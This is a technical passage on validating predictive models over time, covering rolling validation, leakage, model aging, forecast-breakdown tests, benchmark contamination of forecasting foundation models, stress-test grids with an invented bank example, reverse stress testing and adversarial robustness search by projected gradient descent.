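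No choice of window can remove the delay in waiting for outcomes. The subprime model in the study by Rajan and colleagues predicted default within two years, so results for loans made in 2004 were complete only at the end of 2006. By then lenders had already made that year's loans, on which the model would do far worse.

### Retraining or freezing

In the procedure above, the bank trains a new model at every cut-off, so the twenty scores come from twenty models and measure how well the bank will do if it keeps retraining this way. If the bank instead trains one model in January 2020 and scores it unchanged on every later quarter, it learns how that model's performance changes over time. The two tests can give very different results. For example, refitting the subprime model every year cut its shortfall for the 2006 loans by about two fifths.

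The test should match the way the model will be used. A hospital that buys a finished model and cannot retrain it needs a test that leaves the model unchanged. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes such a test. Researchers tuned language models on radiology reports from 2017 and scored them on reports from 2018 to 2022, in 90-day windows. The patients' ages, the share of fractures and the vocabulary of the reports had all shifted since 2017, so the windows tested how the models handled changed data. The researchers used the F1 score, which falls when a model misses fractures or raises false alarms. With ordinary tuning, the smallest model averaged 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100 between windows. A different tuning method raised the average to 0.750 and lowered the standard deviation to 0.084.

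Retraining is also risky, because each round may produce a model that works differently from the last. *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences* (Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to choose successive models that stay similar, tested on medical, image and text data. On average, giving up 2% of predictive power made the sequence of models 30% more stable. A bank that retrains at each cut-off can check for this problem with the models it already has, by counting how many applicants would have received a different decision from the previous version.

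### How the future leaks in

Rolling validation works only if nothing from after the cut-off reaches the model during training. This is easy to get wrong because people usually run the test years later, with a complete database. The timeline below uses a cut-off of January 1, 2023, and the same twelve-month outcome.

| Loan made | Outcome complete | Correct use |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | November 2022 | Train |
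| June 2022 | June 2023 | Leave out |
| February 2023 | February 2024 | Test |

In a hypothetical case, a factory closes in March 2023 and many people in its town stop paying. A validator working in 2026 finds the results of all three loans in the database and trains on the first two because they were made before the cut-off. But the result of the June 2022 loan reflects the closure. The model learns from it that borrowers in this town are risky, which nobody could have known on January 1, 2023, and then appears to predict the defaults among the town's February 2023 loans.

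Leaks can be less visible than this. If the validator fills in missing incomes with an average over the whole database, later incomes affect earlier records. Governments often revise their statistics, so a figure for the last quarter of 2022 downloaded today may differ from the one forecasters had at the time. A random split is the crudest leak, because it puts loans from after the factory closure in both the training and the test set.

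Choosing between models also leaks information. If a team tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best average over the twenty quarters, that average overstates the model's performance, and the team needs a further test period that played no part in the choice. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that developers who set aside the newest part of their training data to choose settings usually got worse models than those who set aside a random part. Setting aside the newest data kept the models from learning from it and led to settings that suited one particular period. The paper's own method of splitting by time did about as well as the random split and gave steadier results. These findings apply only to choosing settings, and the final test still has to use later data.

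### Which estimate comes closest to later error

A rolling score estimates how the model will do in future, and other ways of splitting the data produce other estimates. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) compared eleven of these methods on 62 real data series, including water use, air quality and share prices. They treated the first 70% of each series as the known past and the last 30% as the future. They used each method to estimate the model's error from the past alone, then trained the model on the whole past, measured its error on the future and checked which estimate was closest.

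The methods were of three kinds: cross-validation, rolling and holdout. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the data, splits them into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Blocked cross-validation skips the shuffling, so each part is an unbroken stretch of time. Both train partly on data from after the test period. Rolling methods move forward block by block, training on earlier blocks and testing on later ones. Holdout methods train on an earlier stretch and test on a later one, either once or repeatedly. For the repeated version, Cerqueira and colleagues picked ten random dates, trained on the 60% of the data just before each date and tested on the 10% just after it.

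Repeated holdout gave the best estimates overall, and the single holdout also did well. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error on later data, while methods that keep the data in time order tended to overestimate it. Overestimating is usually the safer mistake. The block-by-block methods did less well than repeated holdout, perhaps because their first rounds train on as little as a tenth of the data and produce unusually poor models. A validator can avoid this by starting the tests later, as the bank in the example does.

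The ranking depended on the type of series. Half of the 62 were stationary, meaning that their average, their variability and the relation between nearby values stayed the same over time. On these, ordinary cross-validation came first and repeated holdout second. On the other half, ordinary cross-validation was among the worst. The journal version, *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* by Cerqueira et al. (2020), covers 174 real series. Like earlier work by Christoph Bergmeir and colleagues, it supports blocked cross-validation for stationary series. It supports repeated holdout for the rest. Time order therefore matters most when conditions change, and a validator looking for a breakdown has to allow for that possibility.

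Even good estimates of error often fail to identify the best model. In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) used ten error-estimation methods to choose among 50 forecasting models on 3,111 series. The methods picked the model that later performed best only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. But the chosen model's error was on average only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than the best model's, though the gap was larger on short series.

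### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues ran the broadest experiment on frozen models in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They tested four standard types of model, from a simple linear one to a neural network, on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each pairing of model and dataset, they simulated thousands of deployments. In each deployment, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and scored it on data from a random number of days later. They divided the later squared error by the error at the time of training, so a value of 2 means the error had doubled.

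Performance deteriorated with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models got worse slowly, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after performing well for a year, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases, the median error hardly changed but the worst quarter of errors grew, so tracking only the median would have missed the problem. Some errors also rose and fell over a yearly cycle, even for flight delays and hospital waits that the models predicted less than an hour ahead. Testing a model trained in winter only on the following summer may therefore make a seasonal effect look like aging.

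The length of the training window also mattered. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had larger seasonal swings in error and higher error peaks than the same network trained on a full year.

Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at the start, so their results don't show how models age in a crisis. Their conclusion that aging is separate from drift in the data and is caused by the models goes too far. A frozen model is a fixed formula, and its expected error can change only if the inputs or their relation to the outcomes change. The experiment does show that this change can be too slight to notice in a plot of the data, and that it may harm one model's predictions but not another's. Monitoring the data for drift therefore cannot replace scoring the model.

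### Telling a break from noise

Scores vary from one window to the next even when nothing has changed, so a bad quarter may be due to chance. To judge whether it is, a validator needs to know how many independent observations the windows contain, which is often far fewer than the number of windows. If each window covers twelve months and starts one month after the last, neighboring windows share eleven months, and a single terrible month lowers twelve scores in a row. Ten years of data contain only ten non-overlapping twelve-month windows.

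Ten years of monthly windows may also contain just one crisis. If crises arrive at random at a constant rate, one crisis in ten years gives a 95% confidence interval from one every 400 years to one every 22 months. A decade with no crisis shows only that crises probably come less often than about once every three years. Shorter windows do not help, because they divide the same history into smaller pieces.

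A permutation test is a simple way to compare two periods with many independent cases. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) uses one to test differences in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Researchers shuffle the data 2,000 times so that any difference between the two sides is due to chance, then count the shuffles (*m*) with a larger difference than the real one. The p-value, the probability of a difference this large by chance, is (1 + *m*)/2001. Adding one prevents a p-value of zero, which matters when researchers test many outcomes at once. At a 5% threshold, about ten of 200 stable models would appear to have broken down by chance.

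Monthly forecast errors are harder to shuffle, because a bad month tends to follow a bad month. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, designed a test for this situation. They define a forecast breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than performance on the data used to fit the model. Their starting point is the surprise loss at each date:

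surprise loss = loss on the new observation − average loss on the fitting data

The loss can be the squared error or another measure. If the model still works as expected, the surprise losses should average about zero over the *n* new observations. The test statistic is

*T* = √*n* × (average surprise loss) / *σ̂*

where *σ̂* measures how much the losses vary. A value above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level. The test works for a model fitted once, for a sliding window and for an expanding one, with a suitable *σ̂* for each. Since any model fits its own training data a little too well, Giacomini and Rossi also provide a correction that removes this ordinary gap.

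The most important term is *σ̂*, which has to account for correlated errors. Suppose a model's squared error averages 1.0 on the fitting data and 1.4 over 60 later months. If a validator treats the months as independent and gets a *σ̂* of 1.5, then *T* is √60 × 0.4 / 1.5, or about 2.1, and the model seems to have broken down. If the months are correlated and the correct *σ̂* is 2.5, *T* is only about 1.2, and the increase in error may be due to chance.

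Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to the Phillips curve, an economic model that predicts inflation from unemployment. They used American data both as first published and as later revised, and found some evidence of a breakdown. They then related the surprise losses to economic conditions and found that inflation volatility and changes in Federal Reserve policy played a large part. This second step helps draw a boundary because it identifies conditions that can recur, rather than only the date of a breakdown.

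The test's mathematics assumes that both the fitting period and the test period are long, so the 5% error rate is unreliable for short histories, such as a dozen windows. The test also averages over the whole test period, so it may miss a severe but brief failure. If the loss rises by 5 for six months out of 120, the average surprise loss is only 0.25. Finally, the test compares a model with its own past, not with the user's tolerance. A very accurate model can show a statistically significant decline and still be good enough, while a mediocre one can cross the tolerance without such a decline.

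### Models that may already contain the test period

Rolling validation assumes that the validator controls what the model learns from. This is not true for pretrained forecasting models such as Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai. Their developers train them once on a huge collection of series, and the models then forecast new series without further training. The training collections come from the same public archives as the test data. A validator can set a cut-off of January 2020 and show the model only earlier values, but the model may already have learned from the later ones during training.

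*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists cases in which test data accidentally leaked into training. One benchmark included three datasets already used to train TimesFM and two other models. Another team compared several models on an electricity dataset that all of them had trained on. Leakage can also be indirect, when the training data contain a different series that moved with the test series, such as readings from a nearby weather station.

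The size of the advantage is uncertain. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) summarizes two earlier measurements. In one, Moirai did better on most of the affected datasets than a version retrained without the benchmark's training data, especially over long horizons. In the other, which looked at indirect leakage, a small model's error changed by about 12% on average.

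Yang and colleagues then ran their own test on daily records from American rain gauges. They confirmed value by value that Chronos's published training files contained 299 test windows from 2010 to 2014, and compared these with 300 windows from other gauges in the same network and years. The windows in the training files were slightly harder to forecast. After correcting for this difference, they put an upper limit of 5.2% on any advantage in the model's loss, or 5.7% when they allowed for neighboring gauges recording the same storms.

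A second experiment suggests why the effect was small. The researchers continued training several models on data that included planted copies of series. The models needed between 8 and 80 repetitions before they forecast a planted series noticeably better, except Moirai, which showed no effect after 320. The researchers estimate that each day of the rain records came up only about once in Chronos's original training. But this result covers one kind of data, and daily rainfall is mostly zeros. A popular benchmark series that appears in many archives could easily reach eight repetitions.

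Testing on data recorded after the model's release prevents leakage, but it makes old and new scores hard to compare. In the rain data, windows from June 2024 onward were easier to forecast than earlier ones, by about twice the difference that Yang and colleagues were trying to measure. A drop in performance after the release date could mean that the model had memorized the old data, that the world had changed, or both.

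### Live benchmarks

Some researchers have responded with live benchmarks, in which developers submit forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes one for energy data, with 186 series and more than 5,000 forecasting rounds. Another, Impermanent, uses activity on the programming site GitHub, such as the number of changes people submit to projects. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) reports that Impermanent's makers have evaluated four pretrained models on it.

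The Khepri comparison, which concerns the carbon emissions of electricity in nine Nordic zones, also shows how a live test differs from a test on recent data. Its main results cover hours after the models were released, but the researchers produced those forecasts when the outcomes were already available, so they had to rely on a preregistered plan to show that the outcomes had not influenced their choices. In a separate live test, a program logs a 96-hour forecast a few hours after midnight each day, before most of those hours have passed.

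TS-Arena's developers call their approach the only one that currently prevents leakage in pretrained forecasting models. *fev-bench* (2025) names an alternative, in which the organizers keep the test data secret and score the submissions themselves. But they must then limit the number of submissions and cannot publish the errors for each series. Developers therefore do not find out where their model fails, which is the most important information for finding an instability boundary.

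A live benchmark can publish such details, but only after a wait that may last months. Its operators also can't control the test conditions. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, point out that live platforms supply fresh data but never repeat a case with one thing changed, so they cannot isolate the cause of an error. Live platforms also cover only what happens while they run. If energy markets stay calm during TS-Arena's 5,000 rounds, another 50,000 calm rounds would measure the models' ordinary error more precisely but would not show how the models behave in an energy crisis.

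## Drawing the boundary from random trials and time windows

Data from later quarters show only how a model performed under the conditions that occurred. But a tester can perturb the records from each quarter to measure how much more stress the model would have withstood. This combines the real changes in borrowers and outcomes across time windows with randomly drawn noise and missing data. The results form a grid with a row for each period and a column for each severity of perturbation, and the instability boundary lies where performance crosses the tolerance.

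Some companies already do something similar. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), an interview study of how teams turn prototypes into working systems, describes two practitioners who tested models on samples with "week-by-week" shifts to imitate the drift they had seen in use.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A bank's model estimates the risk that a borrower will default within twelve months. The bank scores the model's rankings by AUC, here the chance that a random defaulter ranks as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.50, and the lowest score the bank tolerates is 0.70. The test covers loans made in the eight quarters of 2023 and 2024, about 5,000 per quarter, of which 250 defaulted. At a severity of 1.0, the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 10% to stated incomes and debts, and leaves 5% of fields blank. Both figures scale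 in proportion to severity.

1. For each quarter, take the model the bank would have been using at the time, trained only on outcomes known by then.
2. At each of six severities, perturb that quarter's applications 500 times and leave the outcomes as they are.
3. Calculate the AUC for each perturbed copy and average the 500 values. This fills one of the 48 cells.
4. In each row, find the two neighboring severities between which AUC falls below 0.70, and interpolate.

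| Quarter | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| 2023 Q2 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.42 |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.40 |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
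| 2024 Q3 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 1.10 |
| 2024 Q4 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.25 |

In the first quarter of 2023, AUC is 0.74 at a severity of 1.0 and 0.68 at 1.5, so the boundary is

1.0 + 0.5 × (0.74 − 0.70) / (0.74 − 0.68) = 1.33

In the second quarter of 2024, the boundary falls to a severity of 0.70. AUC on the unperturbed data was still 0.75 that quarter, so rolling validation alone would have shown only a small dip, and the model would have passed comfortably. But it would have failed at a severity of 1.0, which it had passed in every earlier quarter. Averaging the quarters before drawing the boundary would also hide this drop, because it would put the boundary at 1.24, where the model's AUC in the bad quarter was only about 0.65.

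Some evidence suggests that real credit models behave this way. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) reports that perturbations designed to fool such models did more damage in volatile periods than in calm ones. Random noise may not follow the same pattern.

Because the outcomes stay as recorded, a severity of 2.0 in a calm quarter represents bad data in calm times, not a recession.

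When the bank compares two models, it should use the same random draws for both. Otherwise, one might win because it drew easier conditions. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) follow this rule in *CombinationTS* when they compare parts of forecasting models. They sample a fixed set of conditions, balanced across datasets and forecast lengths, and score every part under those conditions. Their conditions are training settings rather than damaged inputs, but the reason for using the same ones throughout also applies here.

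### The uncertainty band

With 500 draws per cell, hardly any error comes from the randomness of the perturbations. But every draw perturbs the same 5,000 loans, and a different set of borrowers would have produced a different AUC. Because those loans include 250 defaults, the standard error of an AUC near 0.74 is about 0.018, and more draws do not reduce it.

The bank can estimate an uncertainty band for the boundary by resampling the quarter's loans with replacement, recalculating the row, and noting where it crosses 0.70. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the crossing points form the band. This reuses the stored predictions and requires no new model runs.

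All six cells in a row use the same loans, so they tend to be too high or too low together. Moving the whole first row down or up by 0.035, about two standard errors, moves the boundary from 1.33 to 1.04 or 1.65. The same shifts put the boundary for the bad quarter between 0.25 and 1.05. A cautious bank would use the lower values, 1.04 and 0.25, as its limits.

### False crossings

With 48 cells, some may fall below the tolerance by chance. Suppose the true AUC is exactly 0.70 in every cell, and the bank tests each one with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the cells were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. If the six cells in each row always gave false alarms together, the grid would amount to eight independent tests, and the chance would be 34%. The chance for a real grid is somewhere between these two figures.

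The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 48 and test each cell at about 0.1%. This keeps the overall chance of a false crossing at or below 5% even if the cells are correlated, but the test will miss more small, real declines. If a single cell fails while cells at higher severities in the same row pass, the failure is probably a fluke, because more noise rarely improves a ranking. To check it, the bank needs other loans from the same quarter, because new perturbations of the same loans would repeat the same sampling error.

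The decline in the second quarter of 2024 is too large to dismiss as chance. At a severity of 1.0, AUC was 0.67, compared with an average of 0.734 in the other seven quarters. The gap is 3.3 times its standard error. Even after adjusting for the comparison of eight quarters, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Searching with many kinds of stress

In the example, one number controls both the noise and the missing data. If the bank varied five kinds of stress separately, each at six levels, a full grid would have 7,776 conditions per quarter. With 500 draws per condition, eight quarters would take about 31 million scoring runs, most of them far from the boundary.

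Bisection is the alternative that takes the least computation. The bank picks one direction, such as all five stresses rising in proportion, and finds a severity that passes and one that fails. It then tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the crossing. In the first row of the table, six tests between 0 and 2.5 would narrow the boundary down to between 1.33 and 1.37. However, one of those tests would compare an AUC of 0.7006 with a tolerance of 0.70, so noise could reverse the result. Bisection would then discard the half that contains the crossing and never return to it. Two tests already narrow the range to about 0.6, the width of the uncertainty band, so further tests add little. Bisection also assumes a single crossing, and it locates the boundary only in the chosen direction.

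Level-set estimation covers all directions at once. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for problems such as mapping algae in a lake, where each measurement takes time and battery power. The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at every untested point from nearby results and gives a standard deviation *σ* for each prediction. It applies to the bank's problem as follows.

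1. Test a few conditions and fit the Gaussian process to the AUCs.
2. For each condition, calculate an interval around the predicted AUC *μ*, extending a chosen number of standard deviations *k* on each side.
3. If the whole interval lies above 0.70, mark the condition as a pass. If it all lies below, mark it as a fail.
4. Among the remaining conditions, test the one with the greatest ambiguity, *kσ* − |*μ* − 0.70|. Then update the predictions and return to step 2.
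5. Stop when every condition has a mark.

The ambiguity formula gives higher scores to conditions whose predictions are closer to the tolerance or more uncertain. If *k* is 1.96, a condition with a predicted AUC of 0.71 and a *σ* of 0.01 has an ambiguity of about 0.01. A condition with a predicted AUC of 0.75 and a *σ* of 0.05 has an ambiguity of about 0.05, so the bank tests it first, even though its prediction is further from the tolerance.

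The method also guards against false crossings by widening the intervals as the number of conditions and measurements grows. In the version with a mathematical guarantee, *k* is the square root of 2 ln(*Dπ*²*t*²/(6*δ*)), where *D* is the number of conditions, *t* is the number of the current measurement and *δ* is the accepted chance of any error. For 48 conditions and a *δ* of 5%, *k* starts at 3.8 and reaches 5.2 by the twentieth measurement. The guarantee allows a small margin of error around the tolerance, and it holds only if AUC varies across conditions as the Gaussian process assumes. Gotovos and colleagues point out that finding a boundary from a few samples requires some assumption about the function.

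If the bank's testing budget runs out before step 5, some conditions will have no mark. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) puts these in a separate, undetermined set. A bank should also report them as undetermined rather than assign each one to a side of the boundary.

Some parts of the boundary matter more than others. A bank doesn't need to know exactly where its model fails when 60% of the fields are missing if that never happens. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), on AI controllers for industrial processes, adds a term to the selection rule that favors conditions likely to occur in use. This makes the search more relevant to the failure probability, which the decision to deploy depends on. The method can handle roughly five to ten kinds of stress.

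A Gaussian process usually assumes smooth change, so it can blur a sudden collapse and misplace the boundary. In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) label each tested condition as above or below the threshold instead of predicting the performance figure. They then train a classifier to separate the two groups and spread the next tests along the estimated boundary.

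Betti and colleagues spread the tests out because always choosing the points nearest the current line can miss whole stretches of the boundary. This happened on a strongly curved boundary, where that approach kept testing the same few stretches and the greatest distance between the true and estimated lines was larger than with random sampling. On their most sharply curved example, random sampling was the best method in the early rounds. A bank that knows little about the shape of its boundary should therefore begin with widely scattered tests. It would also have to allow for noise in its AUCs, which the study did not have to do because its simulators always give the same result for the same settings.

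These searches still need many simulator runs when guarantees matter. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, cites a method for finding a region that is safe with high probability. The method needed about 200 runs of an industrial simulator with only two variables. Bousquet concludes that most methods that replace a slow model with a faster approximation still lack the guarantees that certification authorities would require.

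A boundary found in simulation may also be wrong for the real system. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates simulated trials near the conditions in which a robot starts to fail. Its developers planned 500 trials on a real robot arm to test whether the boundary held outside the simulator.

### Rules that describe the failures

A boundary in five dimensions is hard to draw, and explaining it to a loan officer is even harder. Scenario discovery replaces it with a short rule, such as "the model fails when income noise exceeds 15% and more than a tenth of the fields are missing." *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) describes the method as a search for areas of interest in simulation results, such as those where a system is unstable.

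The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box around all the tested conditions and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining conditions. The analyst decides where to stop by weighing coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside the box, against density, the share of conditions inside the box that are failures. A smaller box usually has higher density but lower coverage.

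EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* gives an example with 882 simulated cases, 89 of them of interest. The first box contains 45 cases, all of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. It misses the other 44 cases of interest and requires limits on six variables. An analyst could search for a second box among the remaining cases, or accept some false alarms to get a box that limits fewer variables.

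PRIM needs many cases, which is a problem if each one takes 500 model runs. Arzamasov trains another model on the available results, uses it to label many artificial cases, and runs PRIM on those. This cut the number of simulations by 75% on average. Decision trees are an alternative. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), they often achieve better coverage and density than PRIM, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

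Rules can also expose faults in the test. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) uses them to recognize failures caused by unreasonable inputs. For the bank, a rule that singles out low incomes with heavy noise may only mean that the test produced applicants with negative incomes. Because the algorithm picks the best of many possible boxes, the bank should check a rule's coverage and density on fresh trials before relying on it.

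### Starting from the failure

Reverse stress testing starts from a failure and works backwards to the conditions that could cause it. Many conditions can make a model fail, so the tester needs a way to choose among them. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) selects the most likely combination of risk factors, given that the loss exceeds a threshold. For an AI model, this is the condition with the highest probability density among those where performance is below the tolerance. That condition lies on the instability boundary if ordinary conditions are safe and density falls steadily away from them.

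Suppose that noise *x* and missing data *y*, measured in standard deviations from their usual levels, vary independently and follow bell curves, and that a model fails when 2*x* + *y* is 4 or more. Noise alone causes failure at *x* = 2, but the most likely failing condition, *x* = 1.6 and *y* = 0.8, is about one and a half times as likely. A tester who raised one stress at a time would miss it. If noise and missing data tend to rise together, as they might when a data supplier has problems, joint failures are even more likely. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) therefore looks for shocks that fit the historical relationships between the factors.

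The most likely failing condition is only one point. Another region, further from normal conditions but much larger, may account for more of the failures. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes a broader approach, close to scenario discovery, that simulates many scenarios to find the factors most strongly associated with failure.

In a 2026 reverse stress test, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked each of 110 banks to devise a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its core capital ratio by at least three percentage points (*Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, 2026). The size of the shocks varied widely. If a bank needed implausibly large shocks, the ECB says, its business may carry little risk, or it may look safe only because its stress-test models do not respond enough to the scenario.

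### Stable but useless

Random stress tests of AI models have the same weakness. In *Machine Learning Enabled Early Warning System for Financial Distress*, Pant, Reza and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of 750 households were in financial distress. They followed the households for three rounds over 13 months, training their models on the first round and validating them on the second. They then perturbed inflation, economic growth, borrowing rates and the number of cyber incidents in the validation data and rescored one of the models.

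The model's AUC rose from 0.46 without the shocks to 0.47 with them, too small a change to mean anything with 750 households. Pant and colleagues called this rise "only a slight degradation" and a sign of limited sensitivity to moderate shocks. But both scores are below the 0.50 that guessing would achieve, so the model's ranking carried no information and the shocks could not make it much worse.

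A second model, which sorted households into three levels of severity, was right 99.87% of the time both with and without shocks. The researchers warn that such a score may be an artifact of how the data are structured. If the severity label was calculated from an input that the shocks did not change, the model would score almost perfectly under any conditions.

The severity-by-time grid catches the first problem immediately. With a tolerance of 0.70, a model with an AUC of 0.46 fails before anyone adds noise, so it has no safe region to put a boundary around. Scores based only on the change in performance lack this protection. Varshavskiy, Boboeva and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Model Drift in Developing Economies using Synthetic Data and Outliers*, propose one for default models. For some of their datasets, they trained models on loans from before a real shock, such as a trade conflict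 affecting Tajikistan, and tested them on loans from before and after it. They repeated this over 51 random splits and calculated

stability = 1 − |AUC before − AUC after| / (1 + ln(1 + shift))

where the shift measures how much the inputs changed. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the shift.) The division is meant to excuse a model that faced a larger shift, but it has little effect. Over the range of shifts in the study, from 0.003 to 0.24, it reduces the penalty for a 0.10 fall in AUC only from 0.10 to 0.08. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, an improvement also counts as instability. A model that guessed both before and after the shock would receive a perfect score of 1. Varshavskiy and colleagues partly make up for this with a second measure, which also compares the AUCs of two models.

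### What an outside test cannot certify

The grid does not measure how much a model would change if the bank retrained it on slightly different data. Statisticians call a training algorithm stable if removing one training case rarely changes its predictions much. In the definition that Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, use, an algorithm is stable if

Pr(|*f*ₙ(*X*) − *f*ₙ₋₁(*X*)| > *ε*) ≤ *δ*

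Here *f*ₙ is the model trained on *n* cases, *f*ₙ₋₁ is the model trained with one of them removed, and *X* is a new case. If *ε* is 2 percentage points and *δ* is 5%, the chance that removing one borrower changes a new applicant's predicted risk by more than 2 points must be at most 5%.

A bank may be unable to work out mathematically whether complicated software is stable. It can then only run the software on different datasets and compare the results, which is called a black-box test. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) proved strict limits on what such a test can establish without assumptions about the algorithm or the data. Luo and Barber extended these limits to tests with limited computing and to data with a finite number of possible values.

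Suppose the bank wants at most a 5% chance of certifying an unstable algorithm. If there are too many possible loan applications to try them all, the chance of certifying a stable one is at most about

0.05 × ((1 − *δ*₀) / (1 − *δ*))^(*N*/*n*)

where *δ*₀ is the true rate of large changes and *N* is the number of application records the bank has, with or without known outcomes. Take an algorithm that never makes a large change, so that *δ*₀ is zero, and a bank with 20,000 records that trains on 10,000. The chance of certifying this perfectly stable algorithm is at most 5.5%, barely better than for an unstable one. To reach 80%, the bank would need at least 540,000 records, and it would have to train the model at least 54 times.

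A bank's software could behave well on every dataset the bank can assemble and badly on one containing a kind of record the bank has never seen. The bank could rule this out only by trying practically every possible record, which is feasible for a form with three yes-or-no questions but not for one that asks for income.

*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) proves similar limits for estimating how accurate an algorithm's models will be, and finds that they remain even if the algorithm is assumed to be stable. These limits apply to the training procedure, not to a finished model. A bank can estimate a frozen model's error on a given population from a random sample of cases. But rolling validation with retraining tests the procedure, and eight quarters provide only eight training sets, most of which overlap.

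A bank that needs a guarantee can choose an algorithm already proved stable, such as ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small. It can also average many models trained on random subsets of the data. Averaging makes almost any algorithm more stable, though it may use the data less efficiently.

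## The case for searching for the worst input

The severity-by-time grid shows how a model copes with accidents and with changes in its customers, but not with people who choose inputs to exploit it. Suppose a loan model wrongly approves one in a million randomly perturbed applications. A bank that receives 100,000 applications a year would see this failure about once a decade. But a dishonest broker who discovers which figures trigger it could put them on every client's form, and the bank might then see it every day. Random trials cannot estimate this failure rate because it depends on what the broker does.

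An opponent can also find failures that random draws would almost never reach. Suppose an image classifier fails only when 100 particular pixels each shift in a specific direction, some brighter and some darker. If noise brightens or darkens each pixel independently with equal probability, the chance of producing that pattern is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. An opponent with a copy of the model may be able to calculate all 100 directions at once.

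This is why Webb and colleagues make an exception to their sampling method when an adversary is effective. Testers may then care more about how close the nearest failing input is than about how common failing inputs are.

### Maximizing the loss

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the search as an optimization problem. The tester chooses a set *S* of allowed perturbations, such as all changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. For an input *x* with the correct answer *y*, the tester then looks for the perturbation *δ* that produces the largest loss:

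max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) over all *δ* in *S*

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, and the loss *L* is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The formula contains no perturbation distribution, so testers don't have to estimate how often each perturbation occurs. If even the largest loss is too small for a wrong answer, nothing in *S* can make the model answer that input incorrectly. The model's adversarial robustness is the share of inputs for which this is true.

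Nobody can try every perturbation of an image, so testers use the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The software developers use to calculate gradients for training can also calculate this one, covering all the pixels in a single pass. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start from a random point within the allowed limits around the original image.
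2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
3. Move each pixel a small step up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has passed its limit, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising. Then start again from another random point, and keep the worst image found.

In symbols, each round calculates

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* sgn(∇*L*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

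where *α* is the step size, sgn keeps only the direction of each change, and Π is the correction in step 4. With a limit of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 can reach 128 in four rounds and then stays there.

A search like this can get stuck on a perturbation that is bad but far from the worst. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but the losses on those images were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated inputs with a much higher loss could still exist.

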